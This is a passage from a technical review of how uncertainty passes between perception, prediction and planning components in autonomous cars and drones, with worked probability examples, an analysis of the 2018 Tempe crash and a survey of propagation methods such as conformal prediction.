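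Unfamiliar spread arises when developers train the receiver on cleaner data than it will get in operation. A forecasting network may learn from human-labelled tracks, in which every object has a definite class. If it is then connected to a detector that outputs 60% pedestrian, 30% cyclist and 10% other, it receives a kind of input that was absent from its training data. Its forecast may not be a sensible compromise between a pedestrian's path and a cyclist's. Passing on more uncertainty can therefore make the forecast worse until developers retrain the receiver. *Quantifying and Using System Uncertainty in UAV Navigation* (2022), a conference paper on the drone system, likewise concludes that components must use the estimates properly for performance to benefit.

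Feedback is harder to see in recordings, because they contain only the images that followed the action actually taken. If a car slows down because a detection is uncertain, it collects more images before it reaches the object, and the uncertainty may shrink. If a drone turns away from an uncertain obstacle, the obstacle may leave the camera's view and the uncertainty may persist. Khan and colleagues describe a simple case without any learned component, in which a quadcopter uses a noisy barometer to hold a height of 10 metres. Each correction changes the height that the barometer measures next, and with poor filtering or tuning the drone oscillates around the target. A car can oscillate in a similar way if it brakes when detection confidence falls and accelerates again when confidence recovers at the lower speed.

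### Errors that share a cause

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames, and the car fails to brake in time if it misses her in three frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing her in three given frames is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or one in 8,000. If the three frames always fail together, because whatever hides her in one hides her in all three, the probability is 0.05, or one in 20, which is 400 times higher. The per-frame miss rate is the same in both cases, so they give the same result against a requirement on the share of frames with a detection, like the one for the stop-sign recogniser.

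Complete independence is implausible for consecutive frames. At 20 frames a second, three frames span a tenth of a second, during which the light, the distance and the background barely change. As an intermediate case, suppose 90% of encounters are in clear conditions, where the detector misses 1% of frames, and 10% are in difficult conditions, where it misses 41%. The average is still 5%. Even if misses are independent within each encounter, the probability of three in a row is 0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.41³, or about 0.0069, which is 55 times the probability under full independence. Nearly all of it comes from the difficult encounters.

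A tester can detect this dependence by counting how often a miss is followed by another miss. In the intermediate case, this happens after about 34% of misses, compared with an average miss rate of 5%. The count requires recordings of whole encounters, because a test set of unrelated images contains no consecutive frames.

Dependence also affects how much a receiver's confidence should rise after repeated detections. In the stop-sign example, the object database reached a 77% belief from three frames scored 0.60 only because it treated the frames as independent. If the frames repeat the same evidence, the belief should stay at 60%.

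Two detectors that each miss 5% of pedestrians will both miss one pedestrian in 400 if their errors are independent, and up to one in 20 if they are not. Serban argues that algorithms built on the same constructs have the same weaknesses. He considers diverse redundancy impossible for object recognition because only neural networks perform well enough at it. That goes too far for a whole vehicle, which can combine a camera with radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). But the warning is fair for two neural networks that use the same camera, and even different sensors can fail together for reasons such as heavy rain or a gap in the training data.

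Shared causes can also make an uncertainty estimate too low. If five networks in an ensemble all learned from data that contained no people pushing bicycles, they may all make the same mistake. Their agreement produces a low estimate of epistemic uncertainty where it should be high.

### Why an analysis of failures can miss these faults

In classical safety analysis, analysts identify how each component's output can be wrong and what harm the error could cause. Suppose a detector gives a real pedestrian a 60% score, and the planner brakes only when the score exceeds 70%, so the car does not brake. The detector's most likely class was correct, and the planner followed its specification. An analyst who looks only for a wrong label or a planner that ignores a valid braking request will find neither. The mistake is the 70% threshold, which lets the car drive on despite a substantial chance of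 hitting someone. An analyst can identify the threshold as a design fault only after asking what the car should do at 60%.

A bad decision can also turn out well. Suppose perception estimates a gap between parked vehicles at 2.4 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.25 metres, and the car needs 2.2 metres. The estimate is exactly right and the car gets through. But if the errors are normally distributed, about 21% of gaps with this estimate are too narrow. Checking whether the estimate was correct in this case would not reveal that risk.

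Automatic checks have a similar limit. A range check can catch a speed of 900 metres per second, but Serban argues that such checks are impossible for a probability distribution over a large set of classes. The software can confirm that the probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, but badly miscalibrated probabilities also meet these conditions.

### Extending the dependability taxonomy to uncertainty

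Gansch and Adee, writing for the 2020 Design, Automation and Test in Europe conference (DATE), start from the organisation that develops the vehicle. They treat development as a control loop: engineers observe the world, build models of it, change the vehicle and observe the result. Uncertainty enters where those models are inexact or incomplete. The 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues lists four means of dealing with faults, and Gansch and Adee adapt all four to uncertainty:

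- Prevention avoids uncertainty, for instance by using a simpler architecture or restricting the ODD.
- Removal reduces it, through safety analysis during design and observation of vehicles in the field.
- Tolerance keeps the system safe despite it, for instance through overlapping sensors or networks that estimate their own epistemic uncertainty.
- Forecasting estimates how much remains, to support the decision to release a product.

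They recommend prevention first, because it makes other measures unnecessary. They also argue that tolerance can do little about ontological uncertainty, since engineers cannot build in knowledge of something they have not thought of. Field observation works better for this kind of uncertainty.

The worked example is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which a table of probabilities describes how each variable depends on its causes. One variable is the true object, with a 60% probability of being a car, 30% of being a pedestrian and 10% of being something unknown. The other is the output of a camera classifier. For a real pedestrian, the table assigns 0.90 to the output "pedestrian", 0.005 to "car", 0.045 to "none" and 0.05 to "car or pedestrian". The classifier never outputs "car or pedestrian". The analyst includes that entry, using a way of representing ignorance borrowed from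 evidence theory, because they can't say how the last 5% divides between the two classes.

The probability that the classifier recognises a real pedestrian therefore lies between 0.90 and 0.95. An analyst can carry this range further. If the planner brakes only for the label "pedestrian", the proportion of all objects that are pedestrians for whom it fails to brake lies between 0.3 × 0.05 and 0.3 × 0.10, or 1.5% and 3%. (The row for unknown objects adds up to only 0.9 as printed, but this calculation does not use it.)

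The range describes uncertainty about the failure rate, so it does not show what happens to the classifier's score for any particular pedestrian. Gansch and Adee write that the network can be extended to the complete system, and an analyst could add variables for the score and the planner's response, but their example stops at the classifier's output. The paper adds uncertainty to the vocabulary of dependability. Its tolerance category includes components that estimate their own uncertainty, but the paper does not trace such an estimate through the next interface.

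### When uncertainties interact

Research on self-adaptive systems, which change their own configuration during operation, links uncertainty more closely to decisions. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) uses Weyns's definition of uncertainty as any departure from deterministic knowledge that may reduce confidence in decisions based on that knowledge. By this definition, a 60% score for a real pedestrian counts as uncertainty even though the label is correct. The essay also cites an overview that groups the sources of uncertainty into models, adaptation functions, goals, environment, resources and the managed system.

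Such a list helps an engineer find sources of uncertainty, but the combined effect of two sources can exceed the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a car detects someone who could be a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second or a cyclist riding at 5, and the car will reach the crossing point in two to three seconds, depending on traffic.

| What is uncertain | Possible distance the figure has moved | Width of the range |
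|---|---|---|
| Arrival time only (a pedestrian, 2 to 3 seconds) | 3 to 4.5 metres | 1.5 metres |
| Class only (2 seconds, pedestrian or cyclist) | 3 to 10 metres | 7 metres |
| Both | 3 to 15 metres | 12 metres |

The separate effects add up to 8.5 metres, so the interaction contributes another 3.5. An engineer who sets separate margins for perception and timing and then adds them would not cover those 3.5 metres. To find interactions, the engineer has to vary two uncertainties together and compare the result with the results of varying each alone.

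*Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021), a survey of that research community, notes a particular emphasis on taxonomies, alongside methods for managing uncertainty, and lists open challenges in systems with safety-critical requirements. In the wider field of cyber-physical systems, Khan and colleagues find that studies often concentrate on one domain, layer, technique or type of uncertainty. An engineer studying how perception and planning interact will therefore find more help with naming sources of uncertainty than with measuring how they combine.

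### Whether a fault tree with probabilities is enough

Safety engineers already use fault trees to calculate the probability of an unwanted event, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian. A fault tree works back from the event to its causes through AND and OR gates, and the analyst combines the probabilities of those causes to get the probability of the event.

A fault tree can represent a shared cause of failure, but only if the analyst knows about it. Suppose the probability of a miss in each frame is 0.05. A tree that joins three misses with an AND gate and treats them as independent gives 0.05³, or 0.000125. If the analyst finds that a tenth of all misses come from glare that blinds the camera for all three frames, adding glare as a separate cause gives 0.005 + 0.045³, or roughly 0.0051, about 41 times as high.

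A fault tree can also include the 70% braking threshold. Suppose the detector labels 95% of pedestrians correctly but gives 8% of those a score below the threshold. A tree that includes only wrong labels gives a 5% probability of not braking. Adding "correct label, score too low" raises this to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.08, or 12.6%. The extra cause is not a failure of either component, so an analyst would find it by tracing the interface but not by searching for component failures.

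Gansch and Adee object that fault trees focus on failures, which makes it hard to include a system's nominal performance, and that the standard gates are deterministic. They acknowledge probabilistic extensions but consider them still too limited for general dependencies. They prefer Bayesian networks, in which one variable, such as fog, can influence several components to different degrees. However, each variable's probability table grows exponentially with the number of its causes. A planner variable with three causes, each with four states, needs 64 rows of probabilities that somebody has to justify.

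Ordinary fault trees and Bayesian networks handle feedback poorly because they have no loops. An analyst can copy the Bayesian network for each time step, but must then model how every action changes the next observation. Both methods also usually give an average calculated before the journey, which a planner cannot use to decide whether to brake for one particular figure. A fault tree with probabilities can quantify most interface faults once somebody has found them, but analysts must still search for the faults, and the planner still needs an estimate at run time.

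### What the Tempe collision shows

In the 2018 collision in Tempe, Uber's software lost useful information between perception and path prediction when an object's class changed. The software predicted an object's path from its class and its tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. According to the NTSB, path prediction stopped using that history whenever perception changed the class. The software normally gave a "vehicle" or "bicycle" in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along the lane, but it gave an object classed as "other" no goal and treated it as static.

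The NTSB's timeline shows the effect on the woman crossing the road:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
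| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The repeated changes of class were a sign of uncertainty, but they made the prediction less informative. Until the last entry, each change reset the predicted path to static. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software combined that history with the wrong goal. At 1.5 seconds, it treated the woman as a stationary object and planned to steer to the right of her. She was walking from left to right, so the planned path led towards where she was going.

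The lost time mattered because the software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, and how quickly braking could increase to 5 metres per second cubed. Within these limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph (20 metres per second) needs about 42 metres to stop. Based on the speeds in the timeline, the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the collision, so a correct prediction then would have left just enough room to stop if the brakes responded within about 0.3 seconds. One second later, the car was only about 28 metres away.

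The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and suppressed braking for one second. The NTSB reports that Uber had introduced this delay because it was worried about false alarms and the violent manoeuvres they would cause. The delay was thus a response to known uncertainty in hazard detection, but it applied to every emergency, however strong the evidence. When it ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within the software's braking limits. The software was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

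In this case, perception had recorded a series of positions, but a design rule discarded them when the object's class changed, and the predicted path was wrong. Such a loss need not involve a broken part, since the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

The crash does not show that passing on class probabilities would have saved the woman. The timeline contains no confidence scores, so readers cannot tell whether the classifier was unsure at each change or confidently wrong several times in a row. The NTSB also describes the role of the crosswalk inconsistently. In its factual account, it attributes the missing "pedestrian" label to the absence of a crosswalk, as IEEE Spectrum did. In its analysis, it states that the software could identify pedestrians but could not give them the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. If the analysis is right, a full list of probabilities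 might have included "pedestrian", but the path predictor would still have needed an unbroken history to predict that she was crossing.

Uber's simulation of the crash with later software does not isolate the effect of how uncertainty was passed between components, because several things had changed at once. The later software retained tracking history after a change of class, allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk and no longer suppressed braking. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* records that it included other changes too. In the simulation, the car identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The correct label also removed the uncertainty about what she was, so the simulation did not test how the system would handle that uncertainty.

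Ordinary safety engineering could have addressed much of the problem. A comment on a system-safety mailing list, in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, argues that hazard identification would surely have recognised the object categories as inappropriate. This is persuasive for the missing category, because Uber's training prepared operators for people crossing away from crosswalks. A list of hazards might not have exposed the rule that erased tracking history, but an engineer could find that rule by tracing what path prediction receives when a label changes.

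Other safeguards might also have prevented the death. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking during tests. Volvo simulated the crash with that system on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement and assuming ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

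## Methods for carrying uncertainty through a pipeline

An engineer who finds that an interface drops or distorts uncertainty needs a way to calculate how uncertain the receiving component's output should have been. The simplest case has one uncertain input and one component that adds its own uncertainty.

Suppose a drone's perception component estimates how far the next gate lies to one side, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The controller multiplies this offset by a gain of 1.2 to get a sideways speed, so an error of 1 metre in the offset changes the speed by 1.2 metres per second. The controller is also uncertain about the right speed for any given offset, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per second. The law of total variance gives the variance of the output y when the input x is uncertain:

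Var(y) = E[Var(y | x)] + Var(E[y | x])

E[Var(y | x)] is the average variance that would remain if x were known, which is 0.2² = 0.04. Var(E[y | x]) is the variance that comes from not knowing x, which is 1.2² × 0.5² = 0.36. The total is 0.40, so the standard deviation is 0.63 metres per second. A controller that reports only its own uncertainty gives a standard deviation of 0.2, less than a third of the correct value.

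If the drone can tolerate a speed error of 0.5 metres per second and the errors are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 0.2 implies that about 1% of commands exceed the limit. The correct standard deviation, 0.63, implies that about 43% do. The two terms also show which component to improve. Halving the controller's own standard deviation reduces the total only to 0.61, while halving perception's reduces it to 0.36.

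Adding the variances 0.04 and 0.36 is correct only if the two errors are independent. If their correlation is 0.5, perhaps because both components learned from data with the same gaps, the variance rises by 2 × 1.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.12 and the standard deviation becomes 0.72.

### Linearised covariance

Most components have several inputs and do more than multiply them by a constant. Linearised covariance treats such a component as a straight-line function close to its current input. The software takes three steps:

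1. It runs the component f on the best estimate μ and uses f(μ) as the output mean.
2. It computes the Jacobian J, a matrix that gives the change in each output for a small change in each input.
3. It computes the output covariance as J Σ Jᵀ + Q, where Σ is the input covariance and Q is the component's own.

For the drone's controller, J is 1.2 and the formula gives 0.40 again. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to convert uncertainty about a pedestrian's position in a camera image into uncertainty about their position on the ground, in metres.

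A neural network's weights are uncertain too. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) adds a term of the same form for the weights, plus cross terms for any correlation between errors in the weights and in the input. The full calculation is practical only for small networks, because the covariance matrix for a million weights has a trillion entries.

The method assumes that the function is differentiable, that the mean and covariance describe the input well enough, and that a straight line approximates the function closely enough (*A software framework for stochastic model predictive control of nonlinear continuous-time systems*, 2024). A detection cut-off violates the last assumption. Suppose a score has a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the cut-off is 0.5. The slope of the output at 0.45 is zero, so the formula gives zero uncertainty,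 even though the score has a 31% chance of exceeding the cut-off.

The linear formula can also be wrong for smooth functions. Suppose a cyclist will ride 20 metres in the next four seconds, and her heading is uncertain by 0.3 radians, or about 17 degrees. The distance she covers in the expected direction is 20 cos θ, where θ is the heading error. The cosine is flat at zero, so the linear formula gives 20 metres with no uncertainty. The correct mean is 19.1 metres, with a standard deviation of 1.2.

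The unscented transform handles this case better. It replaces the slope with a few chosen inputs, called sigma points, which together have the same mean and covariance as the input distribution. For the cyclist, three headings are enough, with 0 given weight 2/3 and +0.52 and −0.52 radians given weight 1/6 each. Applying 20 cos θ to each heading and weighting the results gives a mean of 19.1 metres and a standard deviation of 1.2 metres.

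The standard unscented transform gives exact expected values for polynomials up to degree three when the inputs are Gaussian, according to *Unscented and Higher-Order Linear Covariance Fidelity Checks and Measures of Non-Gaussianity* (2025). It needs 2N + 1 points for N inputs, so it suits interfaces that carry few numbers. A message of ten numbers needs 21 runs of the receiving component, but a 64 × 64 pixel colour image would need 24,577. The weights can also cause problems when there are many inputs. *An Unscented PrO Kalman Filter* (2026) reports that with the default settings and 60 inputs, the centre point's weight is about minus one million, and that results can depend strongly on constants that engineers usually leave fixed.

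### Monte Carlo sampling

Monte Carlo sampling draws N possible inputs from the upstream distribution, runs the component on each, and treats the N outputs as a sample from the output distribution. It doesn't require derivatives or a Gaussian assumption. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), international guidance on measurement, describes this procedure for models with any number of inputs and one output.

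The error of the estimated mean shrinks with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many samples. Estimating the probability of a rare event takes far more samples. If the true probability of a collision is 1%, a set of 100 samples has a 37% chance of containing no collisions. Estimating that probability with a standard error of one tenth of its value takes about 9,900 samples.

The samples must also preserve any dependence between the inputs. Suppose a forecaster averages ten recent position estimates for a pedestrian, each with an error whose standard deviation is 0.5 metres. If the software draws the ten errors independently, they largely cancel and the average has a standard deviation of 0.16 metres. But if a camera calibration error shifts all ten positions by the same amount, the correct standard deviation is still 0.5 metres.

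When several components run in sequence, the amount of computation depends on how the software samples their outputs. If it draws 32 outputs from each component for each input that component receives, three components produce 32³, or 32,768, final outputs. It can instead draw one output at each stage and repeat the whole sequence 32 times. This takes much less computation and still represents the combined uncertainty, but makes it harder to tell which component contributed most.

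### Bayesian components in sequence

A Bayesian component treats its own weights as uncertain, as well as its input. The drone pipeline of Arnez and colleagues has two such components. An encoder compresses the camera image x into a vector z of ten numbers, and a controller with weights w turns z into four velocity commands y. The distribution of the commands is a double integral over perception outputs and controller weights:

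p(y | x, D_c, D_p) = ∬ π(y | z, w) p(w | D_c) q(z | x, D_p) dw dz

D_p is the perception training set of 300,000 images, and D_c is the control training set of 17,000. The factor π(y | z, w) is the distribution of commands y that a controller with weights w gives for the vector z. The probability of those weights given the control data is p(w | D_c), and the probability of z given the image x and the perception data is q(z | x, D_p). The integral averages the controller's command distributions over every combination of z and w, weighting each combination by its probability.

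Nobody can solve this integral exactly for neural networks, so Arnez and colleagues approximate it:

1. The encoder processes the image 32 times with dropout switched on, which gives 32 versions of z.
2. Each of the five controllers in the ensemble processes all 32 versions, which gives 32 × 5 = 160 outputs. Each output contains a mean and a variance for every velocity command.
3. The 160 outputs, equally weighted, stand in for the distribution of commands.

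The law of total variance applies here too. For each command, the total variance is the average of the 160 predicted variances plus the variance of the 160 means.

The approximation works only if 32 dropout passes and five trained networks represent the plausible encoders and controllers reasonably well. The controllers must also respond sensibly to the spread of vectors they receive. In the drone pipeline, the calibration error of the final output was 0.0070 with dropout in the encoder, compared with 0.0013 with an ordinary encoder, 32 samples from its predicted distribution and the same type of ensemble. Arnez and colleagues attribute the higher error to the controllers not having seen such spread during training.

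Each image requires 32 encoder runs and 160 controller runs. Arnez and colleagues plan to explore sampling-free methods to save computation and memory. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) presents one that calculates the output mean and covariance directly. In tests on images of handwritten digits with added noise, its results agreed closely with estimates from 75,000 Monte Carlo samples. But a mean and a covariance cannot show that an output has two peaks, as the drone's did when two gates were in view. The drone's software lost this information anyway, because it passed only the average of the predicted velocities to the flight control.

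### Mixtures that keep alternatives apart

A mixture gives each alternative its own distribution and a weight. In the usual Gaussian form, p(y) = Σ π_k N(μ_k, Σ_k), where alternative k has probability π_k, mean μ_k and covariance Σ_k. The next component processes each alternative separately, for example with sigma points, and passes the weights on with the results.

The tracking method of Da Silva Martins and colleagues shows what happens when software merges the alternatives. A tracker has to decide which new detection belongs to which pedestrian, and in a crowd several may fit. The method gives each candidate detection a weight and then replaces the mixture with one Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance:

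μ = Σ w_k μ_k

Σ_total = Σ w_k Σ_k + Σ w_k (μ_k − μ)(μ_k − μ)ᵀ

This is the law of total variance again. One sum is the average uncertainty about each candidate's position, and the other grows with the distance between candidates. Suppose two equally likely candidates are 4 metres apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The merged Gaussian is centred halfway between them, with a variance of 0.09 + 4 = 4.09 and a standard deviation of about 2 metres. Its total spread is right, but, as with the cyclist and the traffic island, its most probable position is one where there is almost certainly nobody.

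Keeping the alternatives separate takes more computation, because the number of combinations multiplies with each road user. *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses 25 alternatives for each road user. A planner that considered every combination would have 625 cases to check for two road users and 15,625 for three. In practice, it has to drop unlikely alternatives or merge similar ones.

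A mixture also helps only if its alternatives correspond to different futures and the list is complete. Ivanovic and colleagues found that Trajectron++, the forecasting network they built on, sometimes produced several very narrow alternatives with nearly the same position and weight, so the mixture seemed to represent general uncertainty about one future.

### Prediction sets with coverage guarantees

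The methods so far depend on the upstream distribution being right. Conformal prediction instead uses held-out data to produce a set of possible outputs, such as a circle around a forecast position, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the true value. This frequency is called coverage. Split conformal prediction, a common version, works as follows:

1. The engineer chooses an acceptable error rate α, such as 5%, and sets aside n calibration examples that the forecaster did not train on.
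2. For each example, the software computes a score that is high when the forecast is poor, such as the distance between the forecast and true positions.
3. It sorts the scores and picks the one with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 199 examples and α = 5%, this is the 190th smallest.
4. For each new forecast, the set contains every position whose score does not exceed the chosen value.

If the 190th smallest error is 1.8 metres, the software draws a circle with a radius of 1.8 metres around each new forecast. The guarantee holds because the error of a new forecast is equally likely to have any rank among the 200 errors, so the probability that it is among the smallest 190 is at least 95%. This requires the calibration examples and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so in practice they should come from the same conditions. The method assumes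 nothing about the network or the distribution of its errors, and it adds almost no computing time during operation.

Coverage is an average over all cases, so, like a low ECE, it can hide much worse results at night.

#### Why two 95% guarantees give only 90%

Suppose perception's set contains a pedestrian's current position in 95% of cases and the forecaster's set contains her future position in 95% of cases. In 100 typical cases, perception misses five and the forecaster misses five. If these are ten different cases, both sets are correct in only 90. In general:

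P(both sets correct) ≥ 1 − α₁ − α₂ = 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.90

Two stages that each guarantee 95% coverage jointly guarantee only 90%, because neither guarantee constrains how their misses overlap. Joint coverage would be 0.95² = 90.25% if the misses were independent and 95% if they always coincided. To guarantee 95% for the pair, each stage needs 97.5%, which makes both prediction sets larger. With ten stages at 95% each, the joint guarantee is only 50%.

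Both percentages must also hold for the inputs each component receives when the pipeline runs. If the developers calibrated the forecaster on human-labelled positions, its 95% does not hold for positions from the detector. They can recalibrate it on the detector's output. Alternatively, the software can compute a forecast set for every position in the perception set and combine them, which preserves the 90% guarantee but produces a much larger region.

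Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, calibrates all stages together to avoid adding up their error rates. For each calibration example, the software runs the whole pipeline and keeps only the highest score from any stage. It then picks one threshold from these maximum scores, as in ordinary split conformal prediction. If the highest score is below the threshold, the others are too, so a 95% guarantee for the maximum covers every stage at once. The stages need comparable scores for this to be efficient. In a car, an engineer would first have to put an error in metres and a class probability on a common scale.

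Kotte tested the method on a pipeline of three language models that find names in text, link them to a database and assign them a type. With a target of 90%, separate calibration reached 86.5% joint coverage, splitting the error rate equally between stages reached 93.4%, and the joint method reached 96.4%. With a target of 80%, the joint method reached only 76.6%. As Kotte defines the scores, each depends on a model's confidence in its own best answer and not on the correct answer. The percentages therefore show how often all scores stayed below their thresholds, not how often the pipeline was right.

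#### What distribution shift does to the guarantee

Rain, a new city or a retrained detector can make the new cases differ from the calibration examples. The 95% guarantee then no longer applies. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that no method can guarantee coverage under arbitrary shift, but that the loss is at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event:

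coverage after the shift ≥ 1 − α − total variation distance

If the distance is 0.10 for each of two stages calibrated at 95%, each stage is guaranteed only 85%, and the pair only 70%.

This bound is hard to use on the road because the two distributions are unknown, which makes the distance between them impractical to estimate. It can also be far too pessimistic. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) derives bounds from the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which compares only the cumulative distributions and is often much smaller. In one of its examples, the possible loss of coverage under the older bound approaches 200 percentage points, so that bound guarantees nothing, while the new bound still permits an interval with 90% coverage in the long run. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) instead proposes giving calibration examples less weight the more they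 differ from current conditions, which reduces the loss if the engineer can tell which examples differ most.

A car that uses prediction sets can also cause a distribution shift itself. Suppose the developers calibrate the forecaster on recordings of a car that drives assertively, then add a planner that slows the car when the sets are large. Pedestrians who see the car slow down may cross earlier than they did in the recordings. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls this endogenous distribution shift. He proposes recalibrating after each change to the controller and derives conditions under which this repeated process converges.

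### Networks that take uncertainty as input

An engineer can also train the receiving network to handle uncertainty directly. Da Silva Martins and colleagues replace each observed position (x, y) with five numbers: the two coordinates, their standard deviations and the correlation between them. The network returns the same five quantities for each future position. It runs only once per forecast, apart from any sampling it already does to produce several futures.

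Ivanovic and colleagues found that adding the variance to the input did not change the network's output uncertainty. They blame the usual training objective, which encourages overconfidence because it rewards the network most for putting all its probability exactly on the true future position. They therefore add a penalty for the distance between the predicted distribution and a Gaussian centred on the true position with the tracker's covariance.

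They tested the result on vehicles in a public driving dataset, using tracks from a real detector and tracker. The table shows how often the true position three seconds ahead fell within one, two and three standard deviations of the forecast:

| Region | Ideal | Trajectron++ | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 39% | 4% | 36% |
| Two standard deviations | 86% | 15% | 55% |
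| Three standard deviations | 99% | 21% | 67% |

The penalty helped a great deal, but the forecasts were still overconfident. Regions that should have contained 99% of positions contained only two thirds of them.

The training objective seems to explain overconfidence only in part. It heavily penalises confident forecasts that turn out wrong, and a network cannot know the true future of a new case, so the objective should favour well-calibrated uncertainty if the training inputs contain realistic errors. It encourages overconfidence mainly when the training data are cleaner than real data, or when the network is flexible enough to memorise them. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) observe in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* that existing benchmarks and methods usually assume perfect input from perception.

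Da Silva Martins and colleagues provide evidence that training data matters. They keep the usual objective but corrupt the training tracks with errors that persist from one moment to the next, as real tracking errors do. At each step, the error shrinks slightly towards zero and then changes by a random amount. In the full version, a second network trained on clean tracks also supplies target positions, but the first network learns its own uncertainty.

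A test on pedestrian tracks from a street in Oxford measured how often regions meant to contain 95% of true positions actually did. For the forecasting network VISTA, coverage was 26% after training on clean tracks, 59% with corrupted tracks and 86% with the full method. The clean-trained version also received the five-number input, so supplying the uncertainty made little difference until the network had trained on noisy data. Part of the improvement came from larger regions, which grew from 0.8 to 8 square metres. For another network, MART, coverage rose from 83% to 97.5% while the regions shrank from 10.8 to 8.8 square metres.

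Filtering the noise out of the tracks before forecasting had mixed effects. For MART, it made the predicted positions more accurate but reduced coverage from 83% to 75%, because the regions shrank by more than half.

These results do not show how the networks would perform on a new street, because the training and test tracks came from earlier and later parts of the same videos. The input uncertainty was also a rough indicator, calculated from the size of the detection box and the confidence score. A network can learn to use such an indicator, but what it learned may not hold for a new detector that produces scores on a different scale.

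### A modular pipeline for crossing an intersection

Xu and colleagues at Cornell University combine several of these methods in a pipeline for driving a car across an intersection without traffic lights. The pipeline passes three kinds of uncertainty between components: the probability of each manoeuvre the other vehicle might make, the covariance of its forecast positions, and the error in the car's estimate of its own position.

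**Tracking and intent.** The tracker runs one filter for each possible manoeuvre, typically going straight, turning left and turning right. After each measurement, it multiplies each manoeuvre's prior probability by how well that manoeuvre explains the measurement, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. It also merges the filters' estimates of the vehicle's current state into one mean and covariance, using the same formula used to merge a mixture.

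For each manoeuvre, the forecaster moves sigma points forward along the corresponding path. Its model assumes that the other driver steers back towards the lane, which keeps the covariance from growing without limit.

The software calculates the collision probability at the forecast step where the gap between the vehicles is smallest. It adds the covariance of the car's own position to that of the other vehicle and calculates the resulting standard deviation σ along the line between them. If d is the expected gap, the collision probability is 1 − Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the expected gap is 1 metre and the standard deviations are 0.4 metres for the other vehicle and 0.3 for the car. Then σ is 0.5 and the probability is 2.3%. If the car ignored its own position error, σ would be 0.4 and the probability 0.6%. The threshold is 1%, so the car would yield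 only if it included its own position error.

**Decision and planning.** If the collision probability for the most likely manoeuvre is at most 1%, the car may use its whole lane. Otherwise, the software removes the area the other vehicle would sweep through, leaving a rectangle. The planner looks for a path inside it, and a safety filter adjusts the acceleration to keep the car there. A straight line between two points in a rectangle never leaves it, so the planner always has a solution and finds it quickly.

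Xu and colleagues simulated 100 crossings with one other vehicle and compared the pipeline with two planners. The deterministic planner assumed that the other vehicle would continue straight at constant speed. The chance-constrained planner received the same manoeuvre probabilities and forecasts as the pipeline but had to keep collision risk within a limit at every step of its path. They also replaced parts of the pipeline one at a time. Crossing times include only successful trials.

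| System | Collisions in 100 trials | Planning cycles without a solution | Time per cycle | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 0 | 0% | 12.7 ms | 11.9 s |
| Chance-constrained planner | 10 | 14.2% | 22.6 ms | 11.9 s |
| Deterministic planner | 36 | 0% | 18.0 ms | 7.7 s |
| Random manoeuvre, treated as certain | 29 | 0% | 7.8 ms | 11.3 s |
| Constant-velocity forecast | 9 | 0% | 6.7 ms | 11.9 s |
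| Near-perfect position measurements | 5 | 0% | 6.8 ms | 11.7 s |

The full pipeline also had no collisions in 100 trials at a three-way intersection and 100 trials with three other vehicles. On small wheeled robots in a 3 × 3 metre test area, it completed one run for each of the three manoeuvres without a collision. In a further run, the other robot zigzagged, matching none of the manoeuvres. The probabilities kept changing, the estimated risk stayed high, and the robot waited until it was safe to cross. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, so these runs did not test a camera or a learned detector.

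With no collisions in 100 trials, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The comparison also does not show how much of the benefit comes from passing on uncertainty. All but one of the deterministic planner's 36 collisions happened when the other vehicle turned left, which that planner could not predict. The chance-constrained planner received the uncertainty but still collided, mainly because it required more clearance than the lane allowed, found no solution and repeated an old command.

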